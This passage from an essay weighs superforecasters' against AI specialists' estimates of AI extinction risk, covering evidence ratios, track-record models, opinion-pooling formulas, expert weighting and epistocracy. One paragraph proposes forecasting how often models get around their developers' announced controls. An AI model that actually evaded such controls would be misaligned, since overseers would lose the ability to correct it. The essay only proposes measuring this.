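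2. On the superforecasters' view, it was 99.62%.
3. Dividing the second by the first gives 1.027, so survival favours the superforecasters by 1.027 to 1.

After waiting most of a century, a minister who initially thought the two estimates equally likely to be right would be about 50.7% confident in the superforecasters, up from 50%.

The minister can observe only one case, because a case here is a whole civilisation developing AI over most of a century. To favour the superforecasters by 20 to 1, a common standard for strong evidence, the minister would need about 113 independent cases in a row without an extinction. The ratios of independent cases multiply, and 1.027 multiplied by itself 113 times is a little over 20. The chance of getting through all 113 without an extinction would be only 3% if the specialists were right about the risk in each case, compared with 65% if the superforecasters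 were right.

The next table compares this with two other questions from the tournament. In one, experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and superforecasters gave 1%.

| Event | Experts | Superforecasters | If it happens, favours experts by | If it doesn't, favours superforecasters by | Cases without it needed for 20 to 1 |
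|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 to 1 | 1.027 to 1 | 113 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 to 1 | 1.11 to 1 | 29 |
| Bostrom affirms that artificial general intelligence exists by 2030 | 9% | 1% | 9 to 1 | 1.09 to 1 | 36 |

In every row, a low estimate can gain only a little support each time nothing happens, while a single disaster would count heavily against it. For most rare events this is tolerable, because people can learn from the disaster and trust someone else next time, but nobody could do that after an extinction. The evidence on the question about Bostrom is uneven in the same way, but everyone will be able to look up the answer.

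Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that track records can't show whether someone exaggerates rare dangers applies strongly to the Brier score, which differs very little between small probabilities. If there is no extinction, the 3% forecast gets a penalty of 0.0009 and the 0.38% forecast gets almost none. That gap is about one-eightieth of the gap between the penalties for forecasting 60% and 70% on an ordinary event that happens.

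One way around the problem is to score people on events that are more common than a catastrophe but connected to it. A good question must be answered soon, draw different probabilities from the two sides, and bear on the risk. Most of the available questions fail at least one of these conditions. Superforecasters and experts on LEAP gave similar probabilities to a smaller AI disaster by 2050, so the answer won't separate them much. They disagreed a lot about AI benchmarks in 2022, but benchmarks only measure AI's capabilities. Both sides of the 2023 adversarial collaboration already expected very capable AI by 2100 and still disagreed about the risk.

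Questions about the response to danger would be more useful, because the two sides may really differ over whether safeguards will work. For example, forecasters could predict whether a company will withdraw a model after a serious safety failure, how long a government will take to act after an AI accident, or how often a model will get around its developer's announced controls. The tournament's next large batch of answers will come in 2030, and the institute hopes it will show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about the long-run risk.

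### Should superforecasters' opinions about AI count?

In an online discussion, one AI safety researcher argued that the views of superforecasters on AI risk should hardly change anyone's mind. The researcher listed four good reasons for deferring to somebody:

1. They have a visibly good record on exactly the subject in question.
2. They come from a field that selects strongly for being right, as mathematics does, because mathematicians can check each other's proofs.
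3. They regularly make arguments that you can see are correct.
4. They are much more intelligent than you and are being honest.

On this view, superforecasters fail all four tests. They have a poor record on AI because they have repeatedly underestimated its progress. They were selected much less rigorously than mathematicians are. The researcher had talked to a few and found that they were sensible but didn't know much about AI, and that they tended to rely on the fact that new technologies have never caused extinction. And they aren't so clever that others should trust them regardless.

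Benchmarks may be a poor measure of AI's effects on the world, but the researcher doubted that superforecasters would have done any better at predicting, for example, the revenue of AI companies. The researcher didn't know of any systematic test of this.

In reply, a commenter in the same discussion accepted that the benchmark results count against superforecasters but questioned how much. Estimating the risk requires judgements about regulation and the spread of technology as well as about AI systems, and nobody has a proven record on all of these. A "domain expert" may then be little more than a person with strong opinions on a complicated subject. The commenter added that if a field can't check who is right, everyone's claim to expertise is weaker, including that of the people who want to ignore superforecasters. The commenter also called part of the researcher's argument circular, because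 it used one view of AI to conclude that people with a different view reason badly.

The researcher partly conceded this last point, agreeing that judging people by whether their arguments seem correct means starting from your own views, but saw nothing wrong with that. The researcher also denied wanting to reject all past cases. The disagreement was about which ones to use, and to the researcher AI seemed more like the arrival of a new species than an ordinary new technology.

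The third test may be reasonable for a specialist, but it doesn't help a minister who can't tell which arguments are correct. It also doesn't fit all superforecasters. Most of the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration were superforecasters, and they still gave very low estimates after studying the other side's case at length. A former employee of a forecasting website reported in the discussion that many professional forecasters knew almost nothing about the arguments and didn't want to learn them, and this may well be true of the other superforecasters. A minister could reasonably give more weight to those who have studied the arguments.

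The first test is the strongest part of the argument, but it has to apply to everyone. AI specialists have a better record than superforecasters on AI progress up to 2025, but nobody who gives an overall estimate of the risk, specialists included, has a record on whether governments and companies can contain a dangerous system.

The reply called for an estimate of how far the benchmark results should shift trust, and a rough one is possible. Suppose a minister starts by trusting the two groups equally, and treats the four AI results as a single piece of evidence that favours the specialists by about 3 to 1. The minister should then be about 75% confident that the specialists are the better guide to AI progress. Now suppose there is only an even chance that being good at forecasting AI progress makes someone better at judging the risk. If it doesn't, the minister is back at 50%. Averaging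 the two cases gives about 62% confidence that the specialists are the better judges of the risk.

That is a real shift towards the specialists, but far from a reason to ignore superforecasters. Someone who treated the four results as independent and thought that skill at forecasting progress carried over completely would end up above 98%. The accuracy report doesn't measure how much of that skill carries over, so the two sides could agree on every number in it and still disagree about this.

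Another participant in the discussion guessed that perhaps 30–60% of people who work full-time on AI safety could become superforecasters if they put in the time. Testing this would be easy and very useful to the safety field. If a few hundred safety researchers entered an ordinary forecasting tournament and did well, sceptics could no longer say that the most worried people have never shown any skill at prediction. A poor result would remove one reason to trust their numbers, though it wouldn't prove them wrong about AI.

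### What happens when everyone follows the best record

Even perfect track records can mislead if experts use them to decide whom to copy. Huang, in *Track Records*, shows this with a computer model of a scientific community. The scientists want to know how often a biased coin lands heads, and each begins with some probability for each of six possible answers, from never to always. The model then repeats the same steps:

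1. Each scientist tosses the coin once and updates their probabilities. Some are better at this than others, because the model adds a different amount of random error to each one's reasoning.
2. Everyone sees how accurately everyone else has predicted the tosses so far.
3. Each scientist picks the colleagues with the best records, between the top 5% and the top half of the community depending on how choosy that scientist is.
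4. Each scientist mixes their own conclusion with the average opinion of those colleagues.

For comparison, Huang ran a version in which scientists rank each other in the same way but never copy. Over 600 runs of 100 tosses, copying the best performers made the community less accurate on average. It also greatly weakened the link between being influential and being right.

Early on, a good record is mostly luck, but the lucky scientists still attract followers, and their mistakes spread. A longer record would be reliable, but by the time one exists, most people hold similar opinions, so their scores barely differ. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, someone who estimates the chance at 70% and someone who estimates it at 72% will have almost the same score even after many tosses.

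Huang tried two remedies. In one, half the scientists chose whom to listen to at random, which preserved more opinions but led some people to listen to poor judges. In the other, nobody listened to anyone else until the 51st toss. Both helped, but waiting improved accuracy much more.

The model is very simple, and other models give more encouraging results. Huang discusses one by Bruner and Holman in which people learn slowly, from experience, whom to consult, and the community ends up relying on its most reliable members. Slow learning seems to explain part of the difference, since it makes people less likely to start relying too soon on someone who was lucky at the start.

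Research on AI risk looks more like Huang's version. Forecasters' records are short and public, and people in the field pay close attention to whoever predicted the last surprise. Four AI results, all driven by the same trend, count as very few coin tosses. AI forecasting is also harder than the forecasting in the model, because Huang's scientists build their records by predicting the same coin whose bias they want to know, whereas AI forecasters build theirs by predicting benchmark results and then give opinions about catastrophe.

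The narrowing gap between superforecasters and experts on LEAP could be a response to evidence or the start of convergence through copying. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which. An organiser can make it easier by collecting everyone's forecasts before they see anyone else's, and by keeping individual scores private until there are enough of them to be informative. In Huang's model, the records worked well as long as nobody copied, so a minister who only observes the forecasters can still learn from their records.

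Waiting for longer forecasting records is risky, though. If the worried side is right, governments may most need to act before 2030, and they will have to decide how much to trust each group before the next set of forecasts can be checked.

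## Can the estimates be combined without picking a winner?

A minister who can't tell which group to trust could pool their estimates, which means combining them into one probability with a formula, such as an average. Pooling fits the equal weight view, on which people who are equally likely to be right deserve equal influence. But there are several formulas, and choosing one is almost the same as choosing an expert when the estimates are very far apart.

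### Two kinds of average

The arithmetic mean of probabilities is the ordinary average. For the 2022 tournament's estimates of AI extinction, 3% and 0.38%, it is about 1.7%.

The geometric mean of odds takes more steps. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.

1. A probability of 3% means odds of 3 to 97, or about 1 to 32. A probability of 0.38% means odds of about 1 to 262.
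2. Multiplying the two odds and taking the square root gives about 1 to 92. (With three estimates one would take the cube root, and so on.)
3. Odds of 1 to 92 mean a probability of 1 in 93, or about 1.1%.

Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer, so people also call this method averaging log odds.

The next table adds the final medians from the 2023 adversarial collaboration, and then replaces the median sceptic with the least worried one.

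| Estimates | Arithmetic mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds | First divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% and 0.38% | 1.7% | 1.1% | 1.6 |
| 20% and 0.12% | 10% | 1.7% | 5.9 |
| 20% and 0.0001% | 10% | 0.05% | 200 |

The choice of formula makes a modest difference to the tournament's combined figure and a sixfold difference to the collaboration's. When one estimate is tiny, the arithmetic mean is about half the larger one, so the worried side almost entirely determines it. The sceptics could lower their estimate from 0.12% to zero and the mean would hardly change. With the geometric mean, one extreme sceptic can make the result arbitrarily small, and an estimate of exactly zero makes it zero regardless of the other estimates. Someone nearly certain of disaster could move it just as far in the other direction.

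### What justifies each formula

The arithmetic mean is right if one of the experts has correctly accounted for all the evidence and the minister has no idea which one. If the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.12%, the overall chance of disaster is about 10%. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes this argument and adds that probabilities are the natural scale for decisions because expected damage is proportional to probability.

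The essay also points out that the geometric mean of odds can give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three things will happen, and three experts each give 50% to a different one and 25% to each of the others. By symmetry, the pooled probability of each should be a third. The geometric mean of odds gives each 32.5%, which leaves about 2.5% unaccounted for. Scaling the three figures up fixes this, but then the pooled probability of one outcome depends on whether anyone asked about the others.

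*Opinion Pooling*, a 2024 survey of these formulas by Elkin and Pettigrew, gives a similar example about the weather. Two forecasters both put the chance of a dry day at 50%, but disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light. Pooling their opinions on "rain" and "no rain" leaves the chance of a dry day at 50%, but splitting rain into heavy and light, then pooling geometrically and rescaling, raises it to 52%, though neither forecaster believes that. In the same way, a pooled estimate of AI catastrophe could change because a questionnaire listed accidents and misuse separately.

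The main theoretical argument for the geometric mean is that it gives the same result whether one pools the estimates before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose both sides of the 2023 collaboration learn something that they agree is ten times as likely if disaster is coming as if it isn't. The geometric mean gives about 15% in either order. The arithmetic mean gives 53% if one pools first and 36% if each side updates first, which looks like a serious flaw.

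Elkin and Pettigrew answer that the weights shouldn't stay equal after the evidence arrives, because one side expected it more than the other did. The worried side thought the evidence about 2.8 times as likely as the sceptics did, so its weight should rise from 50% to about 73%. The arithmetic mean then comes to 53% in either order. This is a good reply if the minister is willing to treat new evidence as a test of the two sides, but it means the arithmetic mean is no longer neutral between them once such evidence arrives.

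The best average also depends on what the number is for. Suppose one engineer thinks a dam has a 10% chance of failing each year and another thinks 0.1%. Somebody deciding whether to sleep below it tonight should use the arithmetic mean, about 5%. Somebody estimating how long the dam will last would instead average the expected lifetimes these figures imply, 10 and 1,000 years, to get 505 years. A dam with a known yearly risk of about 0.2% would last that long on average, and that risk is far below both the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean (1%).

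Tests on questions with known answers somewhat favour the geometric mean. On about 850 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, it got a Brier score of 0.116, compared with 0.122 for the arithmetic mean (lower is better), when both gave more weight to recent forecasts. Without that weighting, the scores were 0.130 and 0.138, so the weighting mattered more than the choice of mean.

Random error may explain the arithmetic mean's weakness. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) explains that such error pushes an average probability towards 50%, because an estimate near either end of the scale has more room to err towards the middle. Someone whose considered view is 0.1% might carelessly say 1%, but can't make an equally large mistake downwards. The median doesn't have this problem, and the average of log odds arguably doesn't either. So there is reason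 to suspect that the arithmetic mean overstates small risks. But this reasoning applies to careless errors, and the participants in the collaboration had thought about their figures for weeks.

Elkin and Pettigrew conclude that no single formula suits every purpose. They list several properties people might want a formula to have, and show that none that produces a single number has them all.

### Who goes into the average

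Before applying any formula, the minister has to decide whether to give equal weight to each group or to each person. The tournament had 80 superforecasters and at least 23 AI specialists. Suppose there were exactly 23 specialists and everyone gave their group's median. The arithmetic mean is 1.7% if each group counts equally, and just under 1% if each person does. If the organisers had recruited 80 specialists and 23 superforecasters, the per-person mean would have been 2.4%.

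Dividing people into groups differently also changes the answer. If the minister treats machine learning researchers and AI safety researchers as separate groups, and both give 3%, the mean across the three groups is 2.1%, even though nobody has changed their mind and there is no new evidence. A campaigner who wanted a higher or lower figure could argue for different groups without disputing the formula.

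Equal weighting assumes that the organiser recruited the right groups, in the right proportions, and defined the boundaries between them correctly, so it is not neutral by default.

### Weighting people by their test results

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to set experts' weights by testing them. In his "classical model", experts answer the study's main questions along with test questions from their own field. The experts don't know the answers to the test questions, but the organisers do or soon will. For each quantity, experts give a low, a middle and a high figure, which they should judge to have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of exceeding the true value.

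The organisers then give each expert two scores:

- The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by luck. About nine in ten true values should fall between the low and high figures. If seven out of ten fall outside, the score is tiny, because a calibrated expert would do that badly only about nine times in a million.
- The information score measures how narrow the expert's ranges are. Doubling it corresponds roughly to halving the width of the ranges. An expert who says that a city has between 100 and 100 million inhabitants will usually be right but isn't much help.

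An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but experts whose calibration is below a cut-off get no weight. The organisers choose the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score. The next table shows an invented example.

| Expert | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 56% |
| B | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 44% |
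| C | 0.0001 | 4 | 0.0004 | 0% (below the cut-off) |

Expert C gave the most precise answers but was usually wrong. Calibration matters most in practice because it varies so much between experts. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 professional studies on subjects such as disease and pollution. In a typical study, the best expert's calibration score was hundreds of thousands of times the worst expert's.

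When Colson and Cooke scored the combined forecasts on the same questions they had used to set the weights, performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies. This test favored performance weights because they had been fitted to those questions. The real quantities of interest usually remain unknown, so Colson and Cooke used about 80% of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to score the result, then repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights won in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if they were no better than equal weights.

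*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended this to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better than equal weights in 42 of the studies. The performance-weighted forecasts were slightly less well calibrated on the new questions than the equally weighted ones (0.43 against 0.54), but they were so much more precise that their combined score was higher.

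Part of the benefit comes from asking experts for ranges. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their middle figures was 533, but the middle of their combined ranges was close to 200, with or without performance weights. Across all the studies, the error from averaging middle figures was typically 1.65 times the error from performance-weighted ranges and 1.46 times the error from equally weighted ranges. So once experts have given ranges, performance weights improve the central forecast only a little.

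These results call for caution, partly because Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both evaluations. In an earlier check, Clemen found that performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be luck, and later checks by Lin and Cheng gave mixed results. These researchers removed one test question at a time. Colson and Cooke argue that this is unfair to performance weights, because removing a question raises the weight of whoever answered it badly. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, McBride and colleagues describe the merits of performance weighting as still in dispute.

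Cooke and colleagues have better evidence that some experts are more skilled than others. They randomly shuffled the answers within each panel, so that each imaginary expert had a mixture of real experts' answers. If differences in performance were only luck, the shuffled panels should have looked like the real ones, but the chance of luck producing a difference as large as the one they found was less than one in a hundred thousand. So it is sometimes worth finding out who the best experts are, but this doesn't avoid picking a winner. The method's advantage over equal weights was greatest in the studies where it gave all the weight to one person.

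### Which test questions would be fair?

Cooke's method needs test questions from the experts' own field, but people disagree about which field covers AI catastrophe. Questions about AI benchmarks would favour machine learning researchers, and questions about wars and elections would favour superforecasters. Either group could reasonably object to being tested on the other's subject.

A fairer test would let each side write half the questions before anyone answered them. It would cover each step from building capable AI to mass death, though the last step would still have no good test questions. The organisers could then calculate separate weights for each step, so someone good at predicting AI progress would have more influence on that step but not on whether governments would contain the damage.

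Even a fair test might not show which side is more accurate. Karger's team compared the third of the tournament's participants who were most worried about AI with the least worried third, and found hardly any short-run questions on which their median answers differed much. If the two groups give the same answers, they will get the same scores. Experts and superforecasters did differ on one question, the cost of the most expensive AI training run by the end of 2024. The median expert expected $65 million and the median superforecaster $35 million. Karger thought both estimates would be too low and the superforecasters' further off, but told Rodriguez and Harris that people's views on such costs had little to do with how worried they were. Karger called the hope of learning who is right about AI risk from two years of results "completely wishful thinking".

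The results so far would justify only small changes to equal weights. The two groups nearly tied on the tournament's resolved questions, which suggests giving each about half the weight, for a pooled estimate of extinction risk from AI of about 1.7%. A minister who went by the questions about AI progress might give the specialists between 62% and 75% of the weight, depending on how far skill at forecasting progress carries over to judging the risk. The pooled estimate would then be between 2% and 2.3%.

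For the collaboration's estimates, giving the worried side 75% of the weight raises the arithmetic mean from 10% to 15% and the geometric mean from 1.7% to 6.2%. The choice of formula still changes the result by more percentage points than the change in weights does.

### Scoring people on what others think

Some methods can score forecasters before the outcome is known by asking them to predict each other's answers. One of these, reciprocal scoring, rewards people for correctly predicting another group's forecast. If each group expects the other to look honestly for the truth, its best strategy is to do the same. People who are better at predicting others' forecasts also seem to be more accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether this holds for forecasts over decades.

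The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the 2022 tournament, which used this method for its long-run questions, the people with the best scores were less worried about every risk. The top-scoring fifth of superforecasters gave AI extinction by 2100 a median probability of 0.088%, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. If reciprocal scores are a good sign of judgement, this is evidence that the risk is lower than either group's median.

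But the method may reward people for knowing the consensus instead of the truth. Superforecasters got better scores than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so they may already know what the others think.

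People also tend to assume that others agree with them. If everyone predicted the group's answer by starting from their own, people with unusual opinions would predict it badly even when their opinions were right. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts, which would have lowered their scores whether or not AI is dangerous. This can't be the whole explanation, because the best scorers would then be close to the typical view, and the best superforecasters were well below it. But 0.088% and 0.38% are less than a third of a percentage point apart, and with so few people in the top fifth, that difference may not mean much.

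Dražen Prelec, a behavioural economist, proposed a method that can favour a minority's answer. People give their own answer and predict what share of others will agree. The method then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted. The standard example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 60% of people say yes and expect 90% to say the same. The other 40% know that the capital is Harrisburg, but realise that many people don't, and expect 55% to say yes. The average prediction is 76% yes and 24% no. But 40% say no, so "no" is surprisingly popular, and it is correct.

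The method works here because the people who know the answer also understand the common mistake. In the dispute about AI, it is less clear who those people would be. Suppose half of a panel thinks the risk of AI extinction is above 1% and expects 70% to agree, while the other half thinks it is below 1% and correctly expects an even split. The average prediction is that 60% will say "above", so "below" is surprisingly popular. The overestimates that Karger and colleagues found could produce this result. But the worried half may have overestimated its support only because its members mostly talk to other worried people, and that would not be evidence about the risk from AI.

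The method also works only if someone in the group has good evidence about the answer. If nobody knows the probability of catastrophe, the surprisingly popular answer is only the opinion with more support than people expected. The method could still help with factual questions within the dispute, such as whether current safety techniques work on a certain kind of model, where a minority may have seen evidence that others haven't.

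### Reporting the estimates separately

Karger warns against assuming that the truth must lie between the groups' estimates, an impression all these methods can give. Both groups' estimates could be too high if people can't tell a probability of 1% from one in a billion, or too low if the most worried experts didn't take part.

Even good experts can all be too high or all be too low, so the best combined estimate may lie outside their range. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who both start at 50%, find independent evidence against a claim and end at 25%. Someone with both pieces of evidence should end at 10%. Suppose the tournament's two groups had each started at 0.1% and reached 3% and 0.38% through independent evidence. Their combined evidence would then support about 10.5%. If they had both started at 10%, it would support about 0.1%. The real groups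 shared much of their evidence, so neither figure is a serious estimate, but the same two opinions can support almost any combined estimate, depending on how people reached them.

A group can also keep both estimates. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss representing a group's opinion by a set of probabilities, such as 0.38% and 3%, or by every value between them. Keeping only the original estimates satisfies all the properties on their list, which no single number can do. For example, a group that bets at a pooled probability of 1.7% will make bets that some members expect to lose, while a group that keeps the range can refuse any bet that any member thinks is bad.

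A set of probabilities gives the most extreme person as much influence as everybody else. Elkin and Pettigrew point out that someone with wildly unsupported views could stretch the range until it was almost meaningless. The final estimates in the 2023 collaboration ran from 0.0001% to 55%, which is too wide a range to be much use to a minister. Reporting each group's median and the range of its middle half would be more useful, though someone would have to choose the groups.

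Ministers sometimes need a number for a calculation, and Karger advises doing the calculation with both estimates. Suppose a safety rule is worth its cost whenever the risk of extinction is above 0.2%. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the specialists' 3% both justify it, so the minister doesn't need to decide who is right. If the rule is only worth its cost above 1.4%, the specialists' estimate justifies it and the superforecasters' doesn't. Pooling the estimates would hide this disagreement and make the decision depend on the choice of formula, because the arithmetic mean (1.7%) is above the threshold and the geometric mean (1.1%) is below it.

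The estimates should come with the reasons for them. Karger thinks policymakers find it hard to rely on a "black box number" from a crowd, and easier to rely on analysts who explain which mechanisms matter. A useful report would give each group's estimate, how the organisers chose its members, what the members assumed about AI progress and precautions, and why they disagreed. If one group gave a low figure mainly because it expected companies to adopt AI slowly, the minister could track adoption and ask that group for a new estimate if companies moved faster than it had expected.

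## What does the disagreement mean for giving experts political power?

Someone who thinks AI could kill a large part of humanity may not want to leave decisions about it to voters who have barely heard the arguments. Epistocracy offers an alternative, and the case for it has three premises:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, and some people know better than most which ones they are.
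2. Other people can find out who these knowledgeable people are.
3. People who know better should have more political power.

If all three premises are true, governments should give the most knowledgeable people more power over AI than everyone else. The dispute over AI catastrophe directly threatens the second premise, because nobody can check who estimates the risk best without already having a good estimate of it. But some critics would reject the argument even if everyone agreed on who the experts were.

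### Knowing better and having authority

Estlund grants for the sake of argument that some people are wiser than others and would use power for the public good. He denies that this alone gives them a right to rule. A doctor may know what a patient should eat without having the right to make the patient eat it. Estlund later called inferring authority from knowledge the "expert/boss fallacy".

Most claims to superior wisdom also fail his test, which requires that nobody subject to a ruler have qualified grounds to object. For example, many sensible people would reject the claim that the pope has the wisdom to govern them, and they would be entitled to do so even if the claim were true.

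Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes is harder to reject, because education helps people judge policies. Estlund accepts that a well-educated population would tend to govern itself more wisely. But he argues that this doesn't justify giving the educated part of a population more votes than the rest, because educated people may share other characteristics that harm their judgement more than education improves it. He calls this the demographic objection.

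An epistocrat could try to answer this objection by choosing educated voters who match the whole population in race, class and gender. If the group turned out to have too few members of some religion, the epistocrat could correct that too. But nobody can reliably measure how many of the chosen voters are racist, and there may be biases that nobody has thought of. Estlund imagines that educated people turn out to be more sexually frustrated than others and govern with an irrational puritanism. He thinks people can reasonably object to a ruling group because it might have an unknown bias like this, and that a reasonable objection defeats the proposal even if the bias doesn't exist.

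A critic of rule by AI experts could point to known sources of possible bias. The experts in the 2022 tournament were far more likely than the superforecasters to have attended an effective altruism meetup. Many other AI specialists work for companies that would lose money if governments restricted AI. These facts are reasonable grounds for refusing to be ruled by either group, even though they don't show that anyone's estimate is wrong.

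### Does the objection also rule out democracy?

In *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, Mulligan replies that Estlund's demographic objection proves too much. He proposes a "viability constraint", under which an objection to one system of government fails if it would also rule out every plausible alternative. He then raises the demographic objection against democracy.

Large electorates have an advantage that the French mathematician Condorcet explained in the 18th century. Suppose voters choose between a right and a wrong option, and each independently has a 52% chance of choosing correctly. If there are more than 2,633 such voters, their majority is more likely to be right than a single ruler who is right 98% of the time. But voters may share biases that outweigh this advantage. Mulligan cites research by the economist Bryan Caplan, who found that Americans tend to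 underestimate the benefits of markets and of dealing with foreigners. Other studies found that Barack Obama received fewer votes in 2008 because of racism.

Worries about unknown biases apply to democracy too. The United States wrongly denied the vote to one group after another, so it may well be excluding some group now without anyone noticing.

Estlund defends democracy as the default. Under majority rule, he says, nobody is formally and permanently subject to somebody else's rule, so epistocracy needs extra justification. Mulligan answers that Mill's scheme also gives everybody a vote, and that officials in democracies already make rules, backed by criminal penalties, without needing citizens' consent. He adds that if coercion always needs justification, the natural default is no government.

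Mulligan seems right that mere suspicion of bias can't be enough to justify an objection, since no government could pass that test. He would require some evidence, though not conclusive evidence. With AI, this stricter standard still allows reasonable objections to both expert and popular rule. The public's estimate of AI extinction changed enormously when the tournament's organisers asked for it differently, and a specialist could fairly object to being governed by such unsettled opinions. The choice between experts and voters must therefore depend on something else, such as how easily each system can correct its mistakes.

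### Looking for competent voters

Even if knowledge did confer authority, somebody would still have to identify the knowledgeable people. Kogelmann (2022) argues in *Finding the Epistocrats* that this can't be done. He mainly argues against Jason Brennan, a philosopher who defends epistocracy by comparing voters to jurors. Nobody would accept a murder verdict from a jury that ignored the evidence, relied on conspiracy theories, couldn't follow the case, convicted out of prejudice or took bribes. Brennan argues that people have the same right to a competent electorate as to a competent jury.

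One of his proposals is an exam that people must pass before they can vote. Another lets everyone vote but gives a council of people who have passed a test the power to strike down laws.

Kogelmann accepts that an exam could exclude people who are ignorant, reason badly or can't understand the issues. It couldn't exclude prejudiced or corrupt voters, because a person can know which policies are wrong and vote for them anyway. A competent voter must also want to do what is right, and examiners can't find that out by asking, since dishonest people would lie.

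Officials might instead use a visible sign of good character, such as volunteering, but Kogelmann argues that any such sign will lose its value once political power depends on it. Suppose 90 of a town's 100 volunteers are well motivated. If the government then gives votes only to volunteers, another 100 people may start volunteering just to get a vote, and the well-motivated share could fall to 45%. The same could happen with AI safety papers. If governments gave power to people who had published them, companies and campaign groups would have a strong reason to help their supporters publish some.

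Brennan answers that most people already vote for what they believe is in the national interest, so the exam doesn't need to test motivation. Kogelmann replies that much of the research Brennan cites is about opinions rather than votes, and that people who don't vote for their own financial gain aren't necessarily voting morally. One of the studies Brennan cites found that racial intolerance and political conservatism best explained why white Americans opposed busing, the transport of pupils between districts to desegregate schools.

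Kogelmann is less worried that people will vote more selfishly when fewer people have a vote. In one experiment, a one-in-eleven chance of deciding the result was low enough that some people who would otherwise have voted selfishly voted morally. Each voter's chance would be far lower in a national election, even if people had to pass an exam to vote. But a panel of AI experts would be much smaller. If the other members are equally likely to vote either way, each member has about a 25% chance of casting the deciding vote on an 11-person panel and about a 13% chance on a 41-person panel. Selfish voting is therefore a more serious danger on an expert panel than in a national election, especially if some members own shares in AI companies.

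Brennan's best answer is that epistocracy only has to be better than democracy. An electorate without its most ignorant and irrational voters might govern better even if some of the remaining voters were selfish. Kogelmann compares this to choosing a car with two dangerous faults over one with five, when the two might cause more accidents. Brennan himself expects that the people who passed an American voting exam would be disproportionately white, well-off, educated and male. If they favoured their own interests, the people the exam excluded couldn't threaten to vote them out. Kogelmann doesn't claim to know which system would do more harm, because there isn't enough evidence.

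Brennan also proposes a "simulated oracle" to reduce the demographic problem. Everybody takes the test, and those who pass vote on behalf of the members of their own demographic group who failed. If 100 people in a group of 1,000 pass, and 60 of them support a ban on some AI system, the scheme in effect counts 600 votes for the ban and 400 against. No race or class loses its share of power. But informed people within every group also disagree about AI, and the scheme gives no reason to think the 60 are right.

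The examiners also need to know which answers are correct. Gibbons (2021), in *Political Disagreement and Minimal Epistocracy*, sets out an argument by the philosopher Julian Reiss that there is no agreed body of knowledge to test:

1. There are no uncontroversial facts in the social sciences.
2. Without such facts, nobody can identify the voters who know more about politics than others.
3. If nobody can identify them, epistocracy isn't feasible.

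Most economists support free trade, but some don't. Social scientists disagree partly because their questions often involve moral values and a generalisation that is true in one country or period may be false in another.

Gibbons rejects the second premise. Examiners could test voters on basic political facts, such as what the candidates propose and how the government spends money. Experts don't disagree about these, and voters who get them wrong may vote for policies they don't want. Gibbons therefore thinks a "minimal epistocracy" based on such facts is feasible, but doesn't claim it would govern better than a democracy.

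An AI exam could likewise ask what current systems can do, or which laws apply to them. Such an exam would be fair, but it wouldn't settle the disagreement, because Bengio and LeCun would both pass. Harder questions might favor one side. Going by Field's survey, an exam on instrumental convergence would probably select slightly more worried voters than an exam on how neural networks learn, so examiners could choose questions to suit their own view.

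### Power over technical questions

A more modest proposal gives experts power only within their own subject. Jeffrey's *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion* defends a system in which specialised institutions issue binding orders because of their knowledge, rather than because elected politicians have delegated power to them. Jeffrey imagines merging the US National Weather Service with FEMA, the federal disaster agency, so that forecasting an emergency would automatically trigger FEMA's powers. Many people blamed the slow response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005 on FEMA's inexperienced director, a presidential appointee, and on local politicians who delayed declaring an emergency.

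According to Jeffrey, limited epistocracy avoids the dispute about who is wise because laypeople don't widely disagree about who the scientific experts are. Each field already has its own standards for judging expertise, and the public trusts those standards. This is plausible for hurricanes, because meteorologists make forecasts every day and everyone can see whether the storm arrives.

People disagree even about which field is relevant to AI catastrophe. Jeffrey also requires that an institution reliably give better answers than outsiders on its own subject, and nobody can show this for any group's estimates of the risk. Jeffrey's argument may work for many scientific questions, but it doesn't justify giving AI specialists power based on their estimates of catastrophe.

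Jeffrey worries about how citizens could object to an institution they ought to both believe and obey. They would be like students whose laboratory director tells them to abandon an experiment because it is bound to fail. The director is probably right, and the students can't find out without disobeying. Citizens have more room to object in the case of AI catastrophe, because experts disagree a lot about it and Jeffrey accepts that disagreement among scientists can be a good reason to doubt what an expert says.

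Jeffrey proposes that institutions leave people some freedom by letting them choose among several ways to comply, depending on their values. During an epidemic, an agency might let people either evacuate or help pay for others to evacuate. Jeffrey admits that the payment could fall hardest on a religious minority with strong reasons to stay.

This would be hard to apply to a possible AI catastrophe. If the worried side is right, a company that chose the riskier option would endanger everyone, and no payment could make up for it.

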